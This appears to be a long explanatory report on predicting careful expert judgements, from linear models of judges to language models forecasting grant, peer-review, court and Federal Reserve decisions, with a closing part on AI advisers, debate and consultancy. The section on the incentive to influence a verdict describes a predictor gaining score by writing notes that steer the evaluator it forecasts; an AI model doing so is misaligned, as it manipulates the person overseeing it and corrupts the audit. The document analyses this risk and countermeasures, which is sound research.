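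The largest review is the working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which covers 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgements. The average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of them. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from G × Rₑ instead of testing each model on new cases, which probably overstates the models' accuracy a little. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.)

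The models' advantage was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts. Experts were about as consistent as novices, so a difference in noise doesn't explain the gap. The main difference was in C, which averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts seem to have used relevant information that the equations missed, or combined the facts in useful ways that a linear equation can't represent. But only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and those tasks differed from the novices' in other ways.

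*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn, on the grounds that real decision makers rarely get either. In the remaining 52 tasks, the model's average gain in accuracy was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts of −0.07 to 0.10. The paper counts the model as ahead in 42 tasks, but its table, which rounds to two decimals, shows the model ahead in 35, tied in six and behind in 11.

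Some models were less accurate than the experts they were based on, including models of managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed (−0.08) and of polygraph interpreters judging who was telling the truth (−0.06). In one study, clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, and both groups were more accurate than models of themselves, by 0.14 to 0.19. Those models used ten facts about each test. In another study of the same task, models with 19 facts were more accurate than the clinicians by 0.05. The studies may have differed in other ways, but adding facts to the model is an obvious remedy when experts use information it lacks.

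A model's accuracy also depends on how its inputs are scaled. In a 1976 study that Dawes describes, Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, given five financial ratios for each firm. The officers were right 74% of the time and models of them 72% of the time. 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled those ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were modeled on.

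### Would equal weights do just as well?

If models are more accurate than experts because they are consistent, the expert's particular weights may hardly matter. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by drawing 10,000 sets of random weights for each task. They fixed only whether each fact raised or lowered the prediction, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried putting all the facts on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the outcomes. The last column is for an equation fitted to actual outcomes and tested on other cases.

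| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Models with random weights predicted about as well as the models of judges or better, and models with equal weights beat the models of judges every time. Bootstrapping worked in these tasks because it combined sensibly chosen facts consistently, and the judges' weights added nothing.

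Weights matter little when the facts aren't negatively correlated. If two facts x and y are on the same scale and uncorrelated, the sums x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each sum gives double weight to a different fact. If x and y have a correlation of −0.5, so that cases strong on one tend to be weak on the other, the correlation between the sums falls to 0.50. An expert's view of how to weigh one fact against the other then makes much more difference.

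Equal weights still depend on expertise, because somebody has to choose the facts and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought people were much better at this than at combining the facts. In the psychosis task, a formula based on known diagnoses added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two, all with the same weight. It reached a correlation of 0.44, against 0.34 for equal weights on all 11 scores. The best possible linear equation reached 0.46, so choosing the right scores mattered far more than adjusting their weights.

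When many outcomes are known, fitting an equation to them is usually better than modeling an expert's judgments, because a model of the expert also reproduces the expert's mistakes. In Hillel Einhorn's study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. These ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but an equation fitted to the survival times predicted survival from the features the doctors had recorded. A model of the doctors' ratings would have been useless here, and Kaufmann and Wittmann put its gain at −0.01.

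Fitting weights takes a lot of data, though. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact before trusting fitted weights over equal ones, so an organiser who lists five facts about each paper would need 75 to 100 outcomes. Ten reviews are also too few to reliably estimate the five weights in a model of Samantha, so equal weights are a safer choice until she has reviewed more papers.

### When the expert is the only available target

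Goldberg proposed bootstrapping only for cases where outcomes are missing. Dawes gives the example of an admissions committee that wants students who will have fulfilling careers. The committee has no precise definition of a fulfilling career, and even with one it would have to wait at least 20 years after the students finished their doctorates to measure the outcome. Other questions, such as the merit of a paper on Samantha's scale, have no outcome at all because they are partly about values. An organiser can then fit an equation only to her judgements.

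Equal weights don't require outcomes either. In 1974, people in Denver disagreed about which bullets the police should use. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet for its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal, and the city council accepted the bullet that scored highest. Equal weights were a reasonable compromise among people with different priorities, but they make less sense when readers trust one person's priorities in particular. If readers follow Samantha because she cares much more about honest data than about large samples, equal weights would ignore that difference.

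Nobody can calculate C without outcomes, and audits don't help. In both worked examples above, the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.75 with Samantha's scores, so an audit would look the same whether the model was more accurate than she was or less accurate.

An organiser can at least estimate how much of the mismatch is noise by asking Samantha to score some papers again after she has forgotten her first answers. The correlation between her two sets of scores estimates the share of their variation that is stable. The model explains 0.75², or 56%, of the variation in her scores. If the correlation between her two sets is about 0.6, nearly everything the model misses is noise, and replacing her with the model is fairly safe. If it is 0.9, about a third of the variation is stable but not explained by the model.

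That third could be knowledge, such as spotting careless data handling, or prejudice, such as marking down authors from obscure universities. The organiser can ask her about the papers where she and the model differ most, and add any good reasons she gives to the list of facts. Language models, which can read the whole paper, may pick up some of these reasons without a list.

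## How well do machine learning systems predict careful expert judgement?

Language models predict experts' verdicts on grant proposals, research papers and court cases better than chance, but often only slightly. In the studies of grant proposals, which give the fairest comparison with people, the models did worse than a second expert. Samantha's readers would need a model that can learn one careful person's standard from a few of her judgements and then predict her verdicts on new cases, and few studies have tested this.

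### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

Careful judgements are slow to collect as training data, because each one can take hours. But a person's answer after 30 seconds is often a rough version of the answer they would reach with more time. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, Oxford University and Ought, 2018) therefore proposed collecting many fast answers and a few slow ones, and training an algorithm on both to predict the slow ones.

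The study used two tasks. In one, people compared quantities from memory, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they used a search engine to judge whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. For each question, they gave a quick probability and then had two chances to revise it. The three periods lasted 15, 60 and 180 seconds for quantities, and 30, 90 and 360 seconds for political statements. A slow answer could therefore take up to 4 minutes 15 seconds on the first task and 8 minutes on the second, far less than the 45 minutes Van Nostrand spent on each claim.

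More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgements. The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow answer to a particular question, whether or not that answer was correct. Evans and colleagues measured the squared distance between the predicted probability and the one the person gave (lower is better). They also hid most of the slow answers from the algorithms during training, to imitate an organiser who can collect only a few. The table shows the errors after training with all the slow answers in the training data and with only 3% of them.

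| Method | Political statements, all | Political statements, 3% | Quantities, all | Quantities, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Answers of similar people | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Hidden factors, as in film recommendations | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
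| Typical answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With all the slow answers, the regression reduced the error by 29% for quantities and 10% for political statements. With only 3% of them, the best methods still achieved about two-thirds of those reductions. This supports using fast answers to replace many slow ones, but the reductions were small even with all the slow answers. The regression also didn't use the text of the question or the identity of the person answering, so it can't predict anything about a question that nobody has answered yet.

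The last row of the table comes from a method that cheats by looking up the correct answer, then predicts the probability people usually give in such cases. It beat every real method on political statements, so an algorithm that knew more facts could have done better. Predicting that everyone would be certain of the correct answer, without accounting for the probabilities people usually give, led to errors of 0.242 and 0.216, much worse than always predicting 50%.

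Evans and colleagues called their dataset seriously limited and unlikely to be a good test of such algorithms. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, and people who started out confident seldom changed their minds. An algorithm also couldn't learn individual standards from the data, because differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, and the best two-thirds of them may all have been equally skilled. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn much from the wording.

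They recommended that future work use questions that need more research, richer answers than a single probability, and far more data per person. They had also started a third task, in which researchers rated how useful machine learning papers were for their own projects. This task was closer to Samantha's work, but too few volunteers took part.

### Teaching a model one person's standards

Modern language models remove one of these obstacles, because they can take a new paper or case as input and already contain a lot of information about its subject. An organiser can use such a model in several ways to predict a particular expert's judgements.

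The easiest method is to put the expert's past judgements and reasons into the prompt. This needs no training, so it would work with Samantha's ten reviews. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model an evaluator's earlier choices and explanations, along with a record of how that person used the rating software. It draws on 4,200 choices by 32 trained annotators, about 130 each. If the expert has written too much to fit into a prompt, a search program can pick out the passages most relevant to each new question.

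Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the expert's answers. It usually needs more data. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests whether models can pick the correct legal holding (the rule a court's decision rests on) from several options. Training a small model on 10,000 examples raised its accuracy from 43.6% to 74.9%. No single reviewer will produce 10,000 careful reviews. Judges come closer because their decisions include long written reasons. *JudgeMeNot* (Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg, 2026) converts the decisions of individual Israeli judges into training exercises and fine-tunes a separate model for each judge. *ALARB* (2025) trains one model on facts, reasons and verdicts from many Arabic-language court cases. On 1,329 unseen cases, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the best models in the comparison.

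Fine-tuning can also make a model's judgements more consistent, though not reliably. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), fine-tuning reduced one model's score on a measure of inconsistency in easy comparisons by more than half, but improved another's by only 3%.

A *reward model* is a predictor of human ratings. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The model gives each answer x a score r(x), and the predicted chance that the person prefers A to B is

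1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the total log score of these predictions on the choices people made. AI companies use reward models to train chatbots, and a later section covers what goes wrong when a system learns to get high scores from one. Developers usually pool many people's choices to get enough data, so the model predicts a typical rater's choices. He and colleagues object that this ignores differences between evaluators, which matter when the aim is to predict Samantha's judgement in particular.

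Whatever the method, the organiser needs to test it on separate judgements, and a random split doesn't always keep them separate enough. *GRACE* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about Canadian law, keeps all the questions about one statute on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model could score well on test questions that nearly duplicate its training examples. Similarly, if Samantha reviewed three papers from the same laboratory, her judgements of them should all go on the same side.

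A high score on unseen cases doesn't show that a model has learned about a particular person either, because it may have learned only what most experts would say. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair, 2026) tests this directly by fine-tuning the same language model on court decisions with and without the judge's identity. Any improvement from adding the identity comes from what the model learned about individual judges.

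### Grant proposals

Two studies compared models with the experts who decide which research gets funded. The larger, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), used six models to score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized Google model that can run offline. The study averaged ten of its scores for each application, using slightly different instructions each time.

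The model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, while the reviewers' rankings had a correlation of 0.24 with each other. The gap was much wider for the panellists who judged the shortlist, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.14 with the model's and 0.38 with each other. But the panellists, unlike the model, had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, so some of their agreement may come from this shared information.

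*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The best correlation between a model and the experts' average scores was 0.33, which was 56% of the correlation between reviewers. Gemma achieved this when given only the titles and summaries. Thelwall and colleagues report that the correlation fell to 0.24 with the full proposals. With so few applications, the drop could be chance, but one would also expect it if the model mostly recognised topics and methods that reviewers tend to like. A well-known 1997 study of these fellowships found that women had to be considerably more productive than men to get the same scores, and an accurate predictor of the scores would reproduce that bias.

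Sandström and Thelwall correctly argue that disagreement between reviewers limits how well any system can agree with them, but this limit is higher than the agreement between two reviewers. Suppose each score is the sum of a merit that all reviewers recognise and some independent personal noise. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of ρ, a perfect predictor of the shared merit has a correlation of √ρ with a single reviewer, because it adds no noise of its own. The British reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.24, so the limit is √0.24, or about 0.49. The model's correlation of 0.19 is about 39% of that limit, although it is close to the correlation between two reviewers. A system that predicts one particular reviewer could exceed the limit, because some of what looks like noise across a group is that reviewer's consistent habits.

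Thelwall and colleagues explain that, in practical terms, a funder using the model to choose the better of two applications would match the reviewers' average ranking 57% to 61% of the time. Guessing would match it half of the time.

These figures probably understate what current systems can do. The applications were confidential, so the researchers had to use offline models, which are much weaker than the best available. The British data also left out parts of each application, including the team and cost sections. Nobody trained the models on past reviews, which an organiser in Samantha's position would certainly do.

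According to Sandström and Thelwall, the Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses a model to pick out the weakest funding proposals, which two experts then read quickly. A proposal is rejected without further review only if both experts agree that it is weak. This has saved a small number of reviews.

### Research papers

Conferences offer more data because some publish their reviews. *Style over Substance?* (2026) covers 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. For each paper, the study compares one human reviewer's score and a model's score with the average of the other reviewers' scores. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the human reviewers scored 0.835, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, GPT-5.5 scored 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.791.

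Claude's result may look more impressive than it is, because the measure (1 minus the distance between two scores on a scale from 0 to 1) rewards cautious guesses. Suppose the papers' merits have a standard deviation of 0.1, each reviewer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each reviewer's score is compared with the average of three others. A typical reviewer would get about 0.82 on this measure, while someone who read nothing and gave every paper the mean score would get 0.88.

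Claude scored a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time. This figure is more informative because giving every paper the same score would get only 50%.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared LLM and human reviews of 300 ICLR papers on similar topics, of which 100 were rejected, 100 were accepted as posters and 100 were honoured with a talk. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed all 300. All three gave clearly higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but none distinguished the talks from the posters. The human reviewers did, with a median score of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

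The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers. The human rating for each paper averages several reviews, while each model wrote only one. The organisers also used the human ratings to make their decisions, so the ratings partly determined the outcomes they are compared with. Still, someone with time to read only a few papers most needs to tell the excellent ones from the good ones.

The models' reviews also criticised papers more often for lacking comparisons with earlier methods, while human reviewers more often raised concerns about the computing power a method needed. A model's score can therefore match a reviewer's for different reasons, and may stop matching when those reasons support different scores.

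Results vary a lot between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher, a little over half the human gap, while Llama and Qwen models showed almost no difference. *ReviewScore* (2025) tested models on a harder task, spotting misinformed points in reviews. Agreement between five leading models of the time and human experts was 0.34 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

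### Courts

Judges consider their rulings carefully and explain them in writing, and many judges produce hundreds of rulings. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict how individual US Supreme Court justices would rule. A model first read a justice's earlier opinions and wrote a profile of the justice's position on 14 issues, such as whether to follow the text of a law or its purpose. The model then received the profile, the facts of a new case and a yes-or-no legal question, but not the justice's name.

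The test used 110 cases in which the justice who wrote the majority opinion and the justice who wrote the dissent answered the question in opposite ways. The model had to predict both answers. Without a profile, the model gets the same information about both justices, so its expected accuracy is exactly 50%. With profiles, ten models averaged 61.7% accuracy. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%, and the weakest was barely above chance.

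With profiles, the models were right about 83% of the majority authors but only 41% of the dissenters. Without profiles, they sided with the majority 91% of the time and were right about only 9% of the dissenters. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models having memorized how the cases ended. The profiles helped a lot with dissenters, but often not enough to keep the models from following the known result.

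The study includes no human forecasters for comparison, but it does show that the profiles are hard to construct. Three annotators with legal training labelled the same opinions on the 14 issues, which took them more than an hour per case. Any two of them gave the same label 69% of the time. Leading models agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The prediction errors may therefore come less from reading the opinions than from applying a short summary to a new dispute.

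Training a separate model on each judge can work better than training one model on many judges. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), Zambrano compared models trained on individual French judges' child custody rulings with a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The best single-judge model reached an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model. The patterns did not carry over to other judges, so the models had learned something about individuals. But the best of many models will look good partly by luck, and a judge who nearly always rules the same way is easy to predict.

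Razumenko and colleagues report that their models' output was "indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges". This comparison tests style and argument. Output can pass it and still give a verdict that the judge would reject, so anyone who needs the verdict has to check it separately.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal, 2026) compares the sentences that 123 retired judges and GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two invented criminal cases. It reports that every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were, and suggests that models could sentence more accurately than people. This comparison has the same weakness as Claude's result on conference papers. When judges disagree widely, any steady answer near the middle will be closer to the average than most of theirs. Two cases are also too few to show whether a model would recognise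 which of many crimes the judges think deserve longer sentences.

### Simulating a committee

Members of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee are good subjects for simulation because they give many speeches and their decisions are public. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built "personas" for 17 of the committee's 19 members. Each persona is GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, given a short biography of the member and a searchable archive of their public statements. The archives range from 83 passages for the newest member to 9,855 for the chair, and contain 24,333 in total.

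Helm and Dassori first checked whether the personas resembled the right people. They asked all of them the same 30 questions and trained a simple classifier to identify whose persona had answered. When the personas could draw on three passages from the archive for each question, the classifier was right 48% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also held back 40 real statements from each member and had that member's persona complete them from the opening words. A second classifier was only slightly better at distinguishing the completions from the real endings than at distinguishing two sets of the member's own statements.

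Resembling someone is different from predicting their decisions. The most recognisable persona had only 83 passages. Helm and Dassori used the personas to rank members by how strongly they favoured higher interest rates, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the members' reputations. Averaging the content of each member's statements, without a persona, gave the same correlation.

The personas' combined answers correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates at 69% of meetings from 2022 to 2025, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common outcome. With eight scheduled meetings a year, that is 22 correct predictions out of 32 instead of 15. This is little evidence of how well the personas predict individual members, because the prediction is for the committee as a whole.

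*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the committee's debate and reported an accuracy of 93.75% for 2023 and 2024, which is 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. With so few meetings, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 70%, even if the test had no other flaws.

Medical researchers have also used models in place of experts. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026) has a model choose between two possible labels for a patient's condition, repeats this for other pairs of labels, and checks whether the choices are consistent. This can expose unreliable judgements, but a model may be consistent and still disagree with every clinician, so the check can't replace a sample of real clinicians' judgements.

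### Predicting an AI judge

Predicting the verdicts of another AI system is much easier to study, because an AI judge can grade many answers cheaply and without fatigue. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, asked 11 models to predict, before answering questions from five datasets, how Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, would grade their answers. The possible grades were "great", "ok" and "bad".

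Without any help, small models usually did no better than guessing, while large ones did fairly well. Ashley and colleagues then gave each model a "report card" with the grade it had received most often on each dataset. This improved the small models' accuracy by up to 55% on average across the datasets. Fine-tuning gave a similar gain of up to 52%.

An organiser shouldn't expect the same gains with a human expert. If 80% of a model's answers to general knowledge questions are judged "great", the model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting "great". A model that follows the report card does almost exactly that, and learns nothing about how good a particular answer will be. Developers can also get thousands of practice verdicts from an AI judge at little cost, whereas Samantha provides ten.

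AI judges also grade some tests of simulated people, so the results depend on the judges' accuracy. *TwinVoice* (2025), a set of such tests, reports agreement of 0.65 between its AI judge and human annotators when ranking answers, and 0.67 between the annotators. The comparison used only 50 items, too few to tell whether the judge is as reliable as the people or clearly worse.

### Leaked answers and hidden clues

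A model may seem to predict a verdict because the verdict was in its training data. This is a serious problem for famous court cases and interest rate decisions. GPT-4o mini's training data runs into 2023, so it may have included some of the decisions that Helm and Dassori's personas predicted, even though the personas' archives contained only earlier statements.

The safest test uses verdicts that did not exist when the model was trained. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez chose models whose training data ended before the papers were submitted, and switched off web search. Samantha's audits would also produce their verdicts after the model was trained.

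When only old cases are available, researchers can hide the names. In *Commit or Abstain?*, the strongest models could often pick the correct holding from the case's citation alone, so they had memorised many cases. Yet hiding names and citations reduced accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. That is reassuring, but a model may still recognise a well-known case from its facts. Zheng and colleagues' design protects better against memorisation, because knowledge of who won gives a score of only 50%. A model could still score above 50% if it had memorised who wrote the two opinions and used the profile to work out which justice it was predicting.

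Leaks can also come from the way researchers prepare the data. In one exercise in *ALARB*, the model gets the court's reasoning and has to give the verdict. The exercise may be useful for training, but it isn't a forecast, since nobody has the reasoning before the court decides.

Near-perfect results are a warning that a model may be following some clue other than the one intended. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two small models to find the step that annotators had marked as the mistake in the record of a failed task. Before fine-tuning, the models found it 5.5% and 51.4% of the time. Afterwards, they found it in at least 310 of 311 unseen records. Further tests altered the records to check whether the models were finding the mistake or following another clue. In one test, the answers that changed still followed the point where the original reasoning had stopped. An organiser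 could test Samantha's papers similarly, for example by removing the authors' names or rewriting the abstract to see whether the predicted score changes.

### Easy cases and unusual ones

Easy cases can make a predictor look better than it is. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models agree with all the justices at similar rates because many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly so. Suppose half of a court's decisions are unanimous, and a justice joins the majority in 70% of the others. A model that always predicts the majority's answer would match that justice 85% of the time without using any information about that justice. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using only cases with a dissent.

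*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) shows the same effect in ordinary lawsuits. Its model used documents filed before the outcome to predict a win, a loss or a settlement, and was tested on later cases than those it was trained on. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common outcome. But its most confident predictions of a win or a loss were right 95% to 97% of the time. If a fifth of the documents were in this confident group, the model's accuracy on the rest would be only about 51%.

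This can still be very useful if the model can identify the easy cases, because Samantha can leave those to it and spend her time on the others. Ought made this a goal of its work with Evans. Its paper *Predicting Slow Judgments* argued that a predictor should detect when a case is unlike any it was trained on, and then ask a person or choose a safe option.

A language model's stated confidence is not always a good guide to whether its predictions are accurate. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), models predicted reviewers' scores and stated their confidence, but the confident predictions were not noticeably more accurate. Organisers should check the models' calibration against real audits rather than rely on stated confidence.

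Unusual cases are a particular problem because they are rare in the audits too. The models did worst on the dissenting opinions and the outstanding conference papers, and a few random audits may include none of these. Fine-tuning can make the problem worse. In *Commit or Abstain?*, the model could decline to answer when the correct holding was missing from the options. Fine-tuning made it much more accurate overall, but also more likely to choose a wrong holding.

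### Experts who see the prediction first

If Samantha sees the model's score before giving her own, she may accept it. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment in which people usually accepted a system's assessment when they saw it first, even when it was wrong. Suppose Samantha would independently agree with the model on 60% of papers, but adopts its score in half of the cases where they disagree. The records would then show 80% agreement. If the organiser trains the next version of the model on these verdicts, it will learn the mistakes she accepted as if they were her own judgements.

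Scoring each paper before seeing any prediction avoids this, but it doesn't make Samantha consistent. The New Hampshire article also describes "criteria drift", in which people refine their standards as they grade. By her eightieth review, Samantha may care more about data handling than she did at the start, and a model trained on her early reviews would keep predicting scores based on her old standard. If she rescores some early papers to measure noise, she will also see this drift.

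Giving more weight to her recent reviews might help, but there is little evidence for it. When Zheng and colleagues did this with the justices' opinions, the average gain over having no profile rose only from 11.7 to 11.9 percentage points.

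## Do the predictors also improve the expert's own judgement?

Predictors can improve an expert's judgement by finding evidence the expert would have missed, but this also lets them steer the verdict. In two recent trials, people judged factual questions more accurately after reading arguments for both answers, but not after hearing from a single adviser assigned to defend one answer.

In the 2019 experiment, the help was sources and models from the forecasters' comments, with the opinions removed. AI predictors can now search much more widely. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. The post adds that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information.

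### The incentive to influence a verdict

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Samantha will give a paper 8 or more. A predictor who reports 60% expects a Brier score of 0.24. If the predictor writes notes that raise the chance to 90%, and reports 90%, the expected score improves to 0.09. Notes that lowered the chance to 10% would work equally well. The predictor therefore gains from any notes that make her more predictable, even if the predictor doesn't care about the paper. At the earlier example's rate of $4,000 per unit of score, with one paper in ten audited, the improvement is worth an average of $60 per paper, which is three times the cost of the honest research in that example.

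The organiser can remove this incentive by paying only for blind audits, in which Samantha sees nothing from the predictors. But predictors then also have to forecast her oversights. Suppose one of them finds a data error that would lower her score from 8 to 4, and there is a 20% chance that she would notice it on her own. Her expected score in a blind audit is 7.2, but readers would rather know that the paper deserves a 4.

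Alternatively, Samantha can write down one score before reading the notes and another afterwards, so that the organiser can look into any large changes. Removing opinions from the notes is a weaker protection, because a predictor can still choose which facts to include.

The organiser could also show her the notes for a random half of the audited papers, though ten audits are too few to reveal much. If her scores differ from the forecasts by about a point, the difference between the two halves' averages has a standard error of 0.63, so only a shift of more than a point could be told apart from chance.

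Blind audits also require an evaluator who works alone. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews in a sample from the ICLR conference were AI-assisted. If Samantha privately asks a language model about a paper and the predictors use the same model, they may agree with her for that reason alone.

### One adviser or two

If notes from one predictor may be slanted, Samantha could read notes from two who disagree. AI safety researchers call this *debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half of the time.

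*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser in a study with 507 participants. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants in the debate group chose between two statements, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

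The gain from debate was partly due to the debate group starting out less accurate than guessing. About half of all participants began with a false belief about the general topic. The final gap between the two groups was about nine percentage points, which could be chance. Judging by the percentages, one group had roughly 90 people and the other 80.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern when people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultation. The gain was largest, at 15.2%, for people who already held mainstream beliefs. Debate therefore helped least when evaluators started out wrong, which is when Samantha would most need it.

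A more capable adviser can make an expert's judgement worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The test was harsh because the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Deferring to a predictor with a good record would do less harm, because the predictor would be wrong less often.

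In Carro and colleagues' study, some participants also discussed the question with each other after the debate, but their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Majority votes among people who had judged separately were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. An organiser with several evaluators could therefore let them all read both sides and then count their votes, without holding a meeting.

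The benefit doesn't reliably carry over to AI evaluators. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Forecasters and reviewers with AI assistants

In the best-known early trial, run in November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on the last day of the year. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model told not to make forecasts.

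Compared with the control group, errors were 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the bad one. One question about the Bitcoin network had a large effect on this result. Without it, the reductions were 41% and 29%.

It is unclear why a deliberately bad assistant helped. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea by 471%, yet its users were about as accurate on that question as the control group, so they can't simply have copied it. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that the trial did not isolate the cause. People who knew nothing about a subject may have benefited from seeing any rough figure, which the control group's chatbot would not give them.

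More recent results depend heavily on how people use the assistant. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which 77 people forecast questions from the betting site Polymarket. Afterwards, Ming sorted the 42 who had access to a language model by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | People | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
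| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without one. The nine who used it to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. Organisers who ask Samantha for a first score before showing her the notes risk the same problem, since she may then read them for support. But these groups are tiny, and Ming did not assign people to them at random, so the worst group may just have contained weaker forecasters. Carro's participants also gave a first answer, and many still changed their minds. A debate always includes the case against the reader's first answer, which someone who asks a chatbot to check a guess may never see.

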